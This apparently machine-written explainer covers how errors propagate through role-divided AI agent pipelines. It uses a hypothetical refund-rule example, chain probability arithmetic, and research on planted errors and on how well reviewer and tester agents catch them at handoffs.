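# Role-divided AI agent pipelines: how errors pass through handoffs and whether reviewer and tester agents catch them

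## Agents with roles, and the work they hand to one another

In a role-divided pipeline, several AI agents with different assigned roles work on one job, each building on another's output. In the standard example, which comes from software, one agent plans a program, another writes it, a third tests it and a fourth reviews it. Researchers took this arrangement from human companies in 2023, along with the expectation that someone later in the process will catch mistakes made at the start. That expectation needs checking, because a later agent often sees only what an earlier one passed on.

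### What makes an agent, and what gives it a role

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop with tools. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a coding agent as a model that reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, takes in the results and repeats until it reaches its goal or hits a stopping condition. Programmers call the software around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that the smallest harness has about 100 lines.

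A role is the part of the job that a developer assigns to one agent, along with the means to do it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its starting instructions, the record of its conversation and the actions it can take. A developer can create two roles from one model by changing any of these.

Instructions are the easiest to change. A role can be as little as a paragraph describing a programmer or a reviewer, placed ahead of the conversation (the "system prompt"). Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, built a simulated software company this way. When they deleted the role descriptions from the prompts, their overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, the lowest of any variant they tried. An agent labelled as a careful, bug-hunting reviewer was more likely to find actual faults than one without such a label, whose feedback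 stayed general. They used GPT-3.5, a weak model by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer models.

Agents with different roles may have different tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers a sample pair of agents: a code reviewer that can read and search files but not change them, and a test runner that can execute commands. A reviewer agent judges work by reading it without running it, while a tester agent judges work by running it or by writing tests that then run. An agent's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, includes a sample agent named "code-reviewer" that also has permission to run commands.

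A third way to separate roles is to restrict what each agent may read. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) used agents to help build a set of programming problems, with one role for the tests and another for the reference solution. Both roles start from the same approved task description, and they are kept separate largely by a rule that neither may look at the other's work or results. An agent that can see the solution while writing tests may copy the solution's mistakes into them.

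### ChatDev and MetaGPT

ChatDev follows the waterfall model of software engineering, in which design, coding and testing happen in sequence. At each step, one agent gives instructions and another responds with a solution, and they continue until they agree. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. For example, the chief executive and chief technology officer discuss the design, and the programmer then works from what they decided.

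Checking comes last. The reviewer first reads the code and discusses it with the programmer, and then the tester works with the programmer using the error messages from running the program. Qian and colleagues expected the reviewer to find faults such as endless loops and missing pieces, and it did. Its most frequent suggestion, at about 35% of the total, concerned a method that the programmer had left unwritten. The tester's most frequent finding was a missing module. These faults show in the code itself or in a crash report. Qian and colleagues measured how well the code matched the user's request by a similarity score between numerical encodings of the two, which is probably too coarse to detect one wrong word in a business rule.

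Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, kept the simulated company and got rid of most of the chat. They compared free conversation between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message gets garbled as it passes from player to player, and made their agents exchange structured documents instead. There are five roles in a fixed order:

1. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document with goals and user stories.
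2. The architect turns that into a list of files, data structures and interfaces.
3. The project manager splits the design into tasks.
4. The engineer writes the code.
5. The quality assurance (QA) engineer writes tests for it.

All documents go into a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds it needs and starts work once everything it depends on has arrived.

Specialist roles were meant to reduce errors by having agents verify intermediate results. Hong and colleagues report that early versions of MetaGPT, in which agents reviewed code only by reading it, missed errors, which they attribute to the model's hallucinations (confident statements with no basis). They then had the engineer agent run its own code, write tests for it and debug it, with at most three retries. The agent that writes the code therefore also does much of the testing.

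In the worked example, the QA engineer writes a small test file after receiving the code. One test requires the program's starting colour to be black, the default set by the engineer who wrote the code. Neither the user's request nor the product goals printed alongside it mention a starting colour, so the test checks only that the code uses the default that engineer chose.

Hong and colleagues also measured what roles add. Starting from a lone engineer, they added the product manager, the architect and the project manager, and the score for working software rose from 1 to 4 on a four-point scale. That is a large gain, but it concerns the agents that come before the code. The comparison has no version with and without the QA engineer, so it leaves the value of the checking role open. (On a later benchmark from Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev got only a third of its programs right.)

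### Forms in use in 2026

Agent teams have since become smaller than the simulated company. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 450 definitions of subagents (specialised helpers to which a main agent delegates tasks) in 131 software projects, most of which defined only one or two. The eleven products that Barbaste and colleagues examined differ a good deal. Aider has a single agent by design, while Claude Code lets a subagent start subagents of its own.

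OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways of connecting agents. A specialist can take over the conversation, or a manager agent can keep control and call specialists as tools. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent where they can, because splitting too early adds prompts, logs and points of approval "without necessarily making the workflow better".

Research systems stay closer to the 2023 layout. In *Agents with Feelings?* (2026), a planner writes one plan, an implementer codes it, and a reviewer sends the code back with comments until the reviewer accepts the solution. In *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (2026), a planning agent lists the tasks and then creates agents to do them, giving each a role, instructions and a model, so the set of agents is not fixed.

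A reviewer whose acceptance releases the work is a gate, a check that work is supposed to pass before the next stage receives it. Many gates in these systems can let work through without acceptance because they limit the number of rounds or retries. The loop in *Agents with Feelings?* ends when the reviewer accepts the work or the rounds run out. ChatDev stops a discussion after ten rounds, and MetaGPT stops debugging after three retries.

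### What crosses a handoff

A handoff is the point at which one agent or person passes work, and responsibility for it, to the next. (OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for a transfer of control over a conversation.) Quite different things can go across:

| What crosses | An example | What tends to stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text | The agreed solution from each phase of ChatDev | The conversation that led to it |
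| Files | Code and tests in a shared project folder | Why the author chose this version |
| A summary | A subagent's closing message in Claude Code | The files and command output behind it |
| Test results | The notice to the reviewer in *Agents with Feelings?* that all public tests passed | Whatever the tests left out |
| Sources | The full conversation so far | Very little, unless a developer filters it |
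| Stated doubts | The heading "Anything UNCLEAR" in MetaGPT's design document | Doubts that never made it into words |

OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite defaults for how much of the conversation one agent passes to another. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history unless the developer filters it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with an empty conversation. It gets its own instructions, a task summary from the main agent and, in most cases, the project's standing instruction file, though Anthropic notes that the built-in planning agent skips that file to save time and cost. The subagent sends back only a final message. When a user chains two subagents, the main agent selects what to pass from the first one's report to the second.

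Short handoffs help avoid swamping the receiving agents with information. This is why Qian and colleagues passed on solutions without the discussion, and Hong and colleagues gave their agents subscriptions for much the same reason. But the receiver of a short handoff cannot tell a firm requirement from a guess unless the sender marks the guess.

Senders may not do that reliably even when the form has a heading for it. In MetaGPT's printed example, the architect wrote "The requirement is clear to me" under the heading for unclear points. Cemri and colleagues list withholding information and failing to ask for clarification among the fourteen ways they saw multi-agent systems fail.

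### A refund rule that passes every check

In a hypothetical example, an online shop wants a program that grants refunds within 30 days of delivery. The planner mistakenly writes "within 30 days of order" in the specification. The coder implements that rule, and the tester writes tests from the same specification. The reviewer compares the code with the specification, finds the same rule in both, and approves the code.

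A customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 11 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. Under the shop's rule the customer is due the refund, because the request comes 25 days after delivery, but the program refuses it because 35 days have passed since the order. The tester may have covered this case with a test that requires a refusal on day 35, and that test passes.

Every agent after the planner did its job as described, and the work at every stage matched what the previous stage had handed over. But it did not match what the shop wanted, and neither the tester nor the reviewer had the information to discover that. Giving them the shop's original sentence might help, but more tests from the same specification, or a more careful comparison of the code with it, would not.

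Small details of the setup can affect whether such a copy arrives. In Claude Code, a refund rule in the standing instruction file would reach custom coder, tester and reviewer agents. If the shop's owner typed the rule into the conversation instead, it would reach them only if the main agent repeated it correctly.

For the coder, the planner's mistake is an upstream error, meaning one made at an earlier stage. It becomes an inherited error once the coder builds on it. The tester inherits it too, which makes the problem worse because the code and the tests now agree, and an agent that later corrected the code to "delivery" would make a passing test fail.

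A check's catch rate is the share of errors it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct work it flags. Both rates depend on which of the two questions defines an error. Suppose the shop runs 100 such jobs. The planner misstates the rule in 10 of them, the coder makes a mistake of its own in another 10, and the other 80 are correct. The reviewer, comparing code with specification, flags 9 of the coder's mistakes, none of the planner's, and 4 of the 80 correct jobs.

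This reviewer caught 9 of 10 errors (90%) when judged against the specification. When the same output is judged against what the shop wanted, the reviewer caught 9 of 20 errors (45%) and had a false alarm rate of 4 in 80 (5%). If it had flagged one of the planner's misstatements, an evaluation against the specification would have counted that as a false alarm.

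## How errors build up along a chain of agents

The refund example follows one mistake through one job. A simple probability model predicts what happens over many jobs, and experiments with real agents show where its predictions are wrong.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a job passes through *n* stages, and each stage independently adds an error with probability *p*. The probability that the job finishes without any errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With six stages and a 5% chance of error at each, that probability is 0.95^6, or 73.5%, so more than a quarter of jobs would contain at least one error.

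Let *c* be the probability that a check catches an error and someone repairs it. With checks, a stage leaves an error behind with probability *p*(1 − *c*), and the chance of clean work rises to (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^*n*. If *c* is 0.6, each stage leaves an error behind 2% of the time, and 88.6% of jobs come out clean.

In this formula, the timing of the checks doesn't affect the result. If a single check at the end finds each error with the same probability of 0.6, each error still has a 40% chance of surviving, and the result is again 88.6%. By this calculation, a developer could keep only the last of the six checks and get the same result.

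The case for checking early must therefore rest on effects that the formula leaves out. Later work may hide an error, so a late check is less likely to catch it. An error may become impossible to repair, for example when the shop's program has already turned customers away. It may also cause errors in later work. The planner's mistake about refunds ended up in the specification, the code and the tests, and a final check that independently finds each of the three errors with probability 0.6 finds them all only 21.6% of the time.

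The table compares one final check with a check at every stage, changing one assumption at a time. It uses six stages, *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.6.

| What changes | One final check | A check at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| The final check catches only 30% of errors | 80.8% | 88.6% |
| Half of the errors found at the end are past repair | 80.8% | 88.6% |
| An uncaught error puts a copy of itself into every later stage, and the final check must find each copy separately | 79.2% | 88.6% |
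| Stage checks also reread all earlier work, with a fresh 60% chance at every error still there | 88.6% | 96.7% |
| Every check has a 2% chance of adding an error of its own | 86.8% | 78.5% |

The last two rows concern the number of checks more than their position. The 96.7% for rereading assumes that each new check has a fresh chance of catching errors the earlier ones missed, which is doubtful if the checkers tend to miss the same errors. Six checks that occasionally spoil good work can also do more harm than one, and at a 2% rate they cancel most of the benefit of checking.

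### When later work builds on a faulty base

All these figures, except those in the row about copies, are based on the assumption that earlier errors do not make a stage more likely to go wrong. One way to test that assumption is to give an agent the same task twice, starting once from sound work and once from its own earlier work.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a series of milestones from the history of each of seven open-source projects, 98 in all. Each milestone is a coherent piece of new functionality, and many depend on earlier ones. In the independent condition, the agent starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point. In the continuous condition, it starts from the code it has built so far, including any mistakes.

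The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. Recall is the share of the tests for the new functionality that the agent gets to pass. Precision is roughly the number of tests the agent fixes, divided by that number plus the number of previously passing tests it breaks.

Frontier models scored above 80% in the independent condition, but the best score in the continuous condition was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. Scores were also lower for later milestones and for those with longer chains of prerequisites, and the milestones that agents completed in full were mostly early ones. These models are older than the best of late 2026, so scores may well be higher now. The gap between the same model's scores in the two conditions matters more here, because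 they would be about equal if earlier errors made no difference.

Part of that gap may come from counting old errors repeatedly. A test that breaks at the third milestone and stays broken can lower precision at later milestones, even if the agent makes no new mistakes. Recall avoids this problem because it covers only new functionality. Cumulative recall rose almost linearly as the projects went on, while precision levelled off for every model. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still build new features but could not stop damage to old ones from accumulating.

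But new work seems to have suffered too. A score above 80% requires an average recall of at least two thirds, and the best recall in the continuous condition was 56%. So the assumption of independence fails in both ways, because old errors stay in the code and new work built on them goes wrong more often.

To see how this happens, Deng and colleagues traced what they call error chains in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6. They took every test that went from passing to failing and followed it through the later milestones until it recovered or the run ended. They labelled each event along the way:

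- **Root cause:** the failure starts here.
- **Induced:** an unrelated change sets off a failure.
- **Inherited:** the failure arrives through a dependency on earlier work.
- **Missing:** the test does not run at all.
- **Healed:** the test passes again.

Inherited and missing events increasingly dominated the later stages. The missing ones matter for anyone who relies on a tester agent, because they mean that an early bug can take away the check on later work. About 57% of all events went back to logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but did it wrongly, and these were also the errors that most often kept later tests from running. (Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the root causes, so the 57% depends on its judgement.)

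An error can damage later work even when every test passes. In one task, an agent had to make the compiler in nushell, a command-line program, report an error when a "break" statement stands outside a loop. The agent deleted the function that tells the compiler whether it is inside a loop and suppressed the error almost everywhere. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere in the code happened to produce the right error. But later features that need to know whether code is inside a loop can no longer use the deleted function.

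The agents ran tests more often as the projects grew, up to about 70% to 80% of the way through, but precision still levelled off. Each agent tested its own code and had a continuous record of its earlier decisions. The experiment shows how inherited errors affect later work, but it had no separate reviewer or tester who might have caught them, and no handoffs between roles where information could get lost.

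### What an amplification factor of 17 means

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to measure how much teams of agents multiply errors. They ran 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a way of organising agents and one of six benchmarks, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total amount of text to reason with. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

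- **Independent:** several agents work on the job without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs.
- **Centralised:** a coordinating agent hands out subtasks and reviews the results before combining them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also talk among themselves.

The best-known figures are for "trace-level error amplification", which compares the errors in a team's trace (the record of what the agents wrote and did on the way to an answer) with those in a single agent's. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure for centralised teams to the coordinator, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

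Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed at every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

The ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's is a different metric, which Kim and colleagues call task-level amplification. Their overall success rates imply a ratio of about 1.18 for independent teams, which failed 63.0% of the time, and 1.01 for centralised teams, which failed 53.7% of the time. Central coordination therefore roughly offset the harm of splitting the work, but it did not make the final result more reliable than a single agent's.

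By another measure in the same experiments, teams with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Depending on the measure, then, a centralised team multiplies errors by 4.4, leaves them roughly unchanged or reduces them by about a fifth. The task-level ratio is the most useful of these for judging whether the finished work is right, and it shows by far the smallest effect.

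Kim and colleagues also tested whether trace-level amplification predicts performance. They fitted a regression that estimates success from several factors at once, including model strength, the number of tools and coordination overhead. Amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658), and its effect was not significantly larger on tasks with many tools (p = 0.332). Kim and colleagues suggest that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between teams better than the spread of errors does.

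Amplification did have a statistically significant association with worse performance where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022, or 0.030 under a stricter test that allows for similarity among results from the same benchmark). This may be because a team has more correct work to spoil on those tasks. But the association was not among the three that survived a correction for testing many factors at once, so it is weak evidence at most.

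The regression is not strong evidence that amplification is harmless, either. Kim and colleagues used the same amplification value on every benchmark for each way of organising agents. The 260 configurations therefore have only five distinct values, so it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from that of anything else that differs between the five arrangements, such as how much the agents communicate.

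Most of these teams also differ considerably from a role-divided pipeline. Their agents work in parallel on the same problem or on parts of it, whereas in a pipeline the coder must wait for the planner. The benchmark closest to a chain is PlanCraft, in which agents craft items in Minecraft and every step changes the materials available for the next. All four kinds of team did worse there than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fixed text budget, because messages between agents used up text that a single agent could use to keep track of the materials. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, single agents solved 52.2% and centralised teams 50.6%, but that difference means little because the sample had only 20 bugs.

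### Following a planted error from agent to agent

An amplification factor gives one number for a whole team. It cannot show which agent let an error through and which one stopped it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a method for this called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It uses planted errors, known mistakes that the experimenters insert on purpose, and it has four steps:

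1. The experimenters run the same workflow twice on the same question, once as it is and once with a planted error, and keep everything else the same.
2. Another language model compares the two runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task.
3. From many such pairs, the experimenters estimate two things for each agent. One is how the planted error and the earlier agents' outputs combine into a difference in what this agent receives. The other is how the agent responds, meaning how much of that difference shows up in what it produces.
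4. They multiply these estimates along the workflow to predict the difference in the final output.

In a made-up example with a single kind of error, a planted error changes the planner's input by 0.5. Each agent passes on a share of the difference it receives, called its response, which is 0.9 for the planner, 0.8 for the coder and 0.5 for the reviewer. The predicted difference in the final output is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.18. An agent with a response above 1 would make the error bigger. If the workflow branches, the predicted difference is the sum of the contributions from all paths between the planted error and the final output.

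With four kinds of error, each response is a matrix instead of a number, because a factual mistake in the input may come out as a hallucination. In Yu and colleagues' notation the prediction is

*ŷ* = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*^*L*)*MBz*

*z* is the measured size of the planted error, *B* maps it to the agents exposed to it, and *M* contains the agents' responses. *W* represents one step from an agent to the next, including the next agent's response, and *L* is the number of steps on the longest path. *C* selects the final output. The main difference from the chain formula, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is that this one uses each agent's measured effect on an error instead of treating every error as persisting.

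Yu and colleagues estimated the responses on one set of questions, then predicted the effects on another set from only the size of the planted error and the structure of the workflow. They tested six workflows with three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 for the three models, where 1 would mean the method ranked every condition correctly. A simpler regression that predicted the final output directly from the planted error, leaving out the agents in between, had an average correlation of 0.47.

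The method did much less well at predicting the size of an effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler regression. The same pattern appeared on ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions that Yu and colleagues compiled from ten areas. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions about photosynthesis, the predicted order was good (a correlation of 0.82), but the predicted sizes were off by 0.39 on average.

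The 0.84 warrants some caution. A language model scored the differences at the start, in the middle and at the end, so any bias in its scoring affects both the predictions and the measurements. Its instructions also included information about the planted error, which it was supposed to ignore. Finally, the scores measure how much the output changed, not whether it became wrong, so an agent that replaces one wrong answer with another also produces a difference.

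REPA also helped locate faults, which can guide repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled some of the agents by making them return a placeholder with no useful content, then restored one agent's normal instructions. Using a version of REPA to choose which agent to restore raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32. This worked better than choosing the agent whose output had changed most, since an agent's output can change a lot merely because its input did. However, a placeholder is much easier to spot than a wrong refund rule, and the method needed an undamaged run of the same question for comparison, which a pipeline in ordinary use doesn't have.

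The most practically important finding is that a factual error does far more damage in shared input than in the input of one agent. This result doesn't depend on the prediction method. Yu and colleagues placed the same kind of error either in the shared input, where it reached every agent that reads that input, or in one agent's input, and checked the final answers against the correct ones. The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and averaged over the six workflows. The error at a single agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Using a stronger model did not prevent the loss. The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every workflow when no error was introduced, but it still lost 21 to 33 points to a shared error.

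A likely explanation is that when only one agent received the error, the others still had correct information, and the wrong claim was either rejected in favor of it or never reached the final answer. With a shared error, no agent had a correct version to compare it with. If so, the refund mistake counts as a shared error even though one agent made it, because every later agent worked from the planner's specification. It would have been more like an error at a single agent if the later agents had also received the shop's original sentence.

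## What happens to an error when work is passed on

An error often changes form as it moves through a pipeline. One agent's wrong number goes into another agent's calculation, the result goes into a sentence, and a reader of that sentence may never see the wrong number. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, argue that these changes make errors increasingly hard to catch, so checks should come early. They tested this on a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports.

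### One false figure in four forms

The researcher agent copies figures from a company's official filings. The analyst computes changes and ratios from those figures, the writer turns the results into a short narrative, and the reviewer checks the narrative for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion.

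1. The researcher hands over a raw number. To notice the error, the analyst would need the filing. Without it, the analyst can only ask whether $71.2 billion is plausible, and for a company of Boeing's size a figure 12.8% too high is plausible.
2. The analyst computes that costs rose 8.3% on the previous year. The calculation is correct, so repeating it reveals nothing. The writer would need to know which two numbers went into it, and would need the filing to check them.
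3. The writer reports that costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions. A checker now needs evidence about the cause as well as the number. With the example's numbers, the previous year's cost works out at about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would mean a fall of 4%. Correcting the number alone would leave an explanation for a rise that never happened.
4. The reviewer approves the report as sound analysis. Whoever receives it would need to know that the reviewer had no filings and could only check whether the report agreed with itself.

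In Singh and Pawar's example, the $71.2 billion is still in the final text, so anyone with the filing could look it up. Their statement that the later stages destroy the information needed to verify the original claim would be true if the writer had kept only the 8.3%.

### 346 planted errors

The experiments used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real company filings with expert answers. After the researcher agent finished, Singh and Pawar changed two or three figures in its output, planting 346 errors in total. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other three agents then ran as usual. In the first experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

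Two checkers then examined the text from every stage. One, a model judge (GPT-4o), looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings or answers. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The other, a simple program, compared numbers with the known answers, the supporting passages and a copy of the researcher's text from before the errors were added. It flagged 91.9%, 73.1%, 65.0% and 67.1% for the same four stages. In the final reports, 23.7% of the planted errors were flagged by neither checker.

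These are shares of all 346 errors, whether or not the false figure was still in the text. In a later experiment without any checks, the proportion of false figures still present fell from 96.8% after the researcher to 60.7% after the reviewer. Most of that loss came at the writer's stage, presumably because a narrative of 300 to 500 words leaves many numbers out. A judge cannot flag a figure that is gone, so part of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% probably reflects errors that dropped out, not errors that became harder to see. The two experiments used different models, so it is hard to know how large that part is. (A figure that drops out may also leave a false percentage behind.)

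Better judges caught more errors. On the researcher's text, where errors should be easiest to find, Llama 3 70B flagged 51.4% of them and Qwen3.5-397B flagged 87.0%. All the models found false percentages easier to catch than false dollar amounts, which often looked plausible. But Singh and Pawar don't report the judges' false alarm rates, and a judge that flagged every number would score 100%.

### Early checks, or checks that can correct

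The experiment behind the paper's main claim tested three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks, the second ran the comparing program once after the reviewer finished, and the third ran it as a gate at each of the three handoffs and passed its corrections to the next agent. Planted errors survived in 60.7% of cases with no checks, 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with the gates. The share of reports free of planted errors was 18.6%, 20.0% and 68.6%, respectively.

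Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", and say that their design changes only the timing. The design also changes whether errors can be corrected after a check. The gates could correct errors, but the end check ran after the last agent and could only record them. It therefore could not have lowered the survival rate however many errors it caught, and the 2.3-point difference from no check is presumably chance variation between runs. A fair test of timing would need a final check that can send the report back for repair.

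The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how well such a check might do. In that experiment, the program still flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text. If an agent had removed all of those, at most 32.9% would have survived, compared with 58.4% for the end check that could not correct and 16.2% for the gates. On that estimate, more than half of the gates' advantage comes from allowing corrections. The estimate mixes results from two models and assumes perfect repair, which is generous because even with the gates, the next agent dropped the false figure without putting in the right one in 87 of the 266 cases the gates caught.

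The gates also had the known answers and a clean copy of the text, and a company with both would not need the pipeline. A gate in real use would have to find the right passage in a long filing and decide whether it refers to the same quantity, so it would probably catch a smaller share of errors. Its interventions would probably also be wrong more often than the 1 in 266 that Singh and Pawar found.

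The paper's advice on where to spend money has a similar problem, because it also relies on shares of all 346 errors, including those already gone by the time the later gates ran. The paper reports that the first gate caught 75.4% of errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%, and concludes that the third is hardly worth having. The last column below divides each gate's catches by the errors still in the text when it ran, assuming that every error a gate flagged was still there.

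| Text from | False figures present, no checks | False figures present, with gates | Next gate flagged, of all 346 | Next gate flagged, of those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | no gate | no gate |

By this measure, the second gate did nearly as well as the first. The third did worse, but it had only about 85 errors left to find, and these may have been the hard ones. Although the first gate flagged three quarters of the errors, 70.2% of the false figures still appeared in the analyst's output. The largest drop in false figures came after the second gate.

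Some evidence for early checking remains. The program had the right answers at every stage, but its detection rate still fell from 91.9% to 73.1% after the analyst reworked the figures. In the other experiment, few false figures dropped out at that point, so calculation probably does make errors harder to match with a source. The experiment shows most firmly that comparing figures with reliable answers at each handoff, and correcting them there, removes most planted errors. It does not show that a final check with the same answers and power to correct would fail.

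Singh and Pawar also had an evaluator that didn't have the answers score the reports for internal consistency, from 1 to 5. Reports from the gated pipeline scored 3.93, those with the end check 4.44 and those with no check 4.16. Singh and Pawar treat the lower score as a real drawback of gating. But the end check changed nothing in the reports, so the 0.28-point difference between reports with the end check and those with no check is presumably noise, and it is larger than the 0.23-point difference between gated reports and those with no check. The gated reports, which scored lowest, also had by far the fewest false figures.

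### Chains in which later agents reduce errors

Other experiments found that errors shrank along the chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. They split every answer into single claims and used reference facts and a model judge to score how poorly the claims were supported (0 is best). In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

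Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Tracking individual claims helps explain how both could fall. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims changed from wrong to right, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and in 3.8% of cases the later agent spoiled or removed a claim that had been right. Deleting a doubtful claim improves the support score but may also remove something true.

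Part of the improvement comes from which model went last. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama 3 70B always third, because Llama's average over all its answers matches the third agents' average to six decimal places. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. Going last therefore improved the same model's score by 0.08 to 0.09, a bit more than half of the headline drop. Its accuracy was practically the same in both positions, which suggests that the loss of accuracy had more to do with the choice of last model than with passing work on.

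These chains differ from the financial pipeline in ways that make errors easier to correct. Every agent received the original question and all earlier answers, and each had to answer that same question. A model trained on some biology can also detect a false claim about DNA without looking anything up, but it is much less likely to detect a wrong figure for Boeing's spending in a particular year.

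Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They classified the failures in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9% of these debates, they found a failure to recover, for example when agents saw a correction and ignored it. A high figure is expected, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from an error.

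Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but failures to recover occurred in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Groups ended up right about a third of the time when most agents started out wrong, and wrong about 9% of the time when most started out right. The rate of recovery from a wrong majority varied by subject, from 61% on medical questions to 11% on ethics questions.

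Access to evidence made the biggest difference. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither giving the agents explicit roles nor increasing their number from three to seven had a detectable effect. Pitre and colleagues did not study software agents that work through shared files, so the result about roles may not apply to a coding pipeline. The result about evidence fits the refund example, where seeing the shop's original sentence would have helped the later agents more than adding another agent.

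### Copying a message and reworking a document

Whether an error survives a handoff also depends on what the agent has to do with the text. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested the simplest case by passing a short work brief through six agents in a row. The brief contained twelve facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to write out the complete brief again.

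A strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts through all six steps in each of the five formats that Zeng tried. It lost none when instructed to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. Asking each agent to work out which item was most urgent before rewriting the brief made no measurable difference. A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format.

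Using the small model, Zeng then replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains. In matching chains without the change, the right name survived in 86% to 100%. The agents copied the wrong name about as faithfully as the right one, and nothing else in the brief pointed to the right person. The planted error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. However, little else depends on a name, and a wrong deadline that other dates depend on might do more harm.

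Strong models do much worse when they have to rework a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should together restore the original document. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one. Each edit ran in a new session with only the documents and the instruction, much like a handoff. The documents came from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography.

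After 20 edits, similarity to the original was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4, an average loss of about 25%. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Newer models may do better, since scores had been rising fast. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored 14.7%. In a longer run, GPT-5.4's score kept falling after 20 edits and was below 60% after 100.

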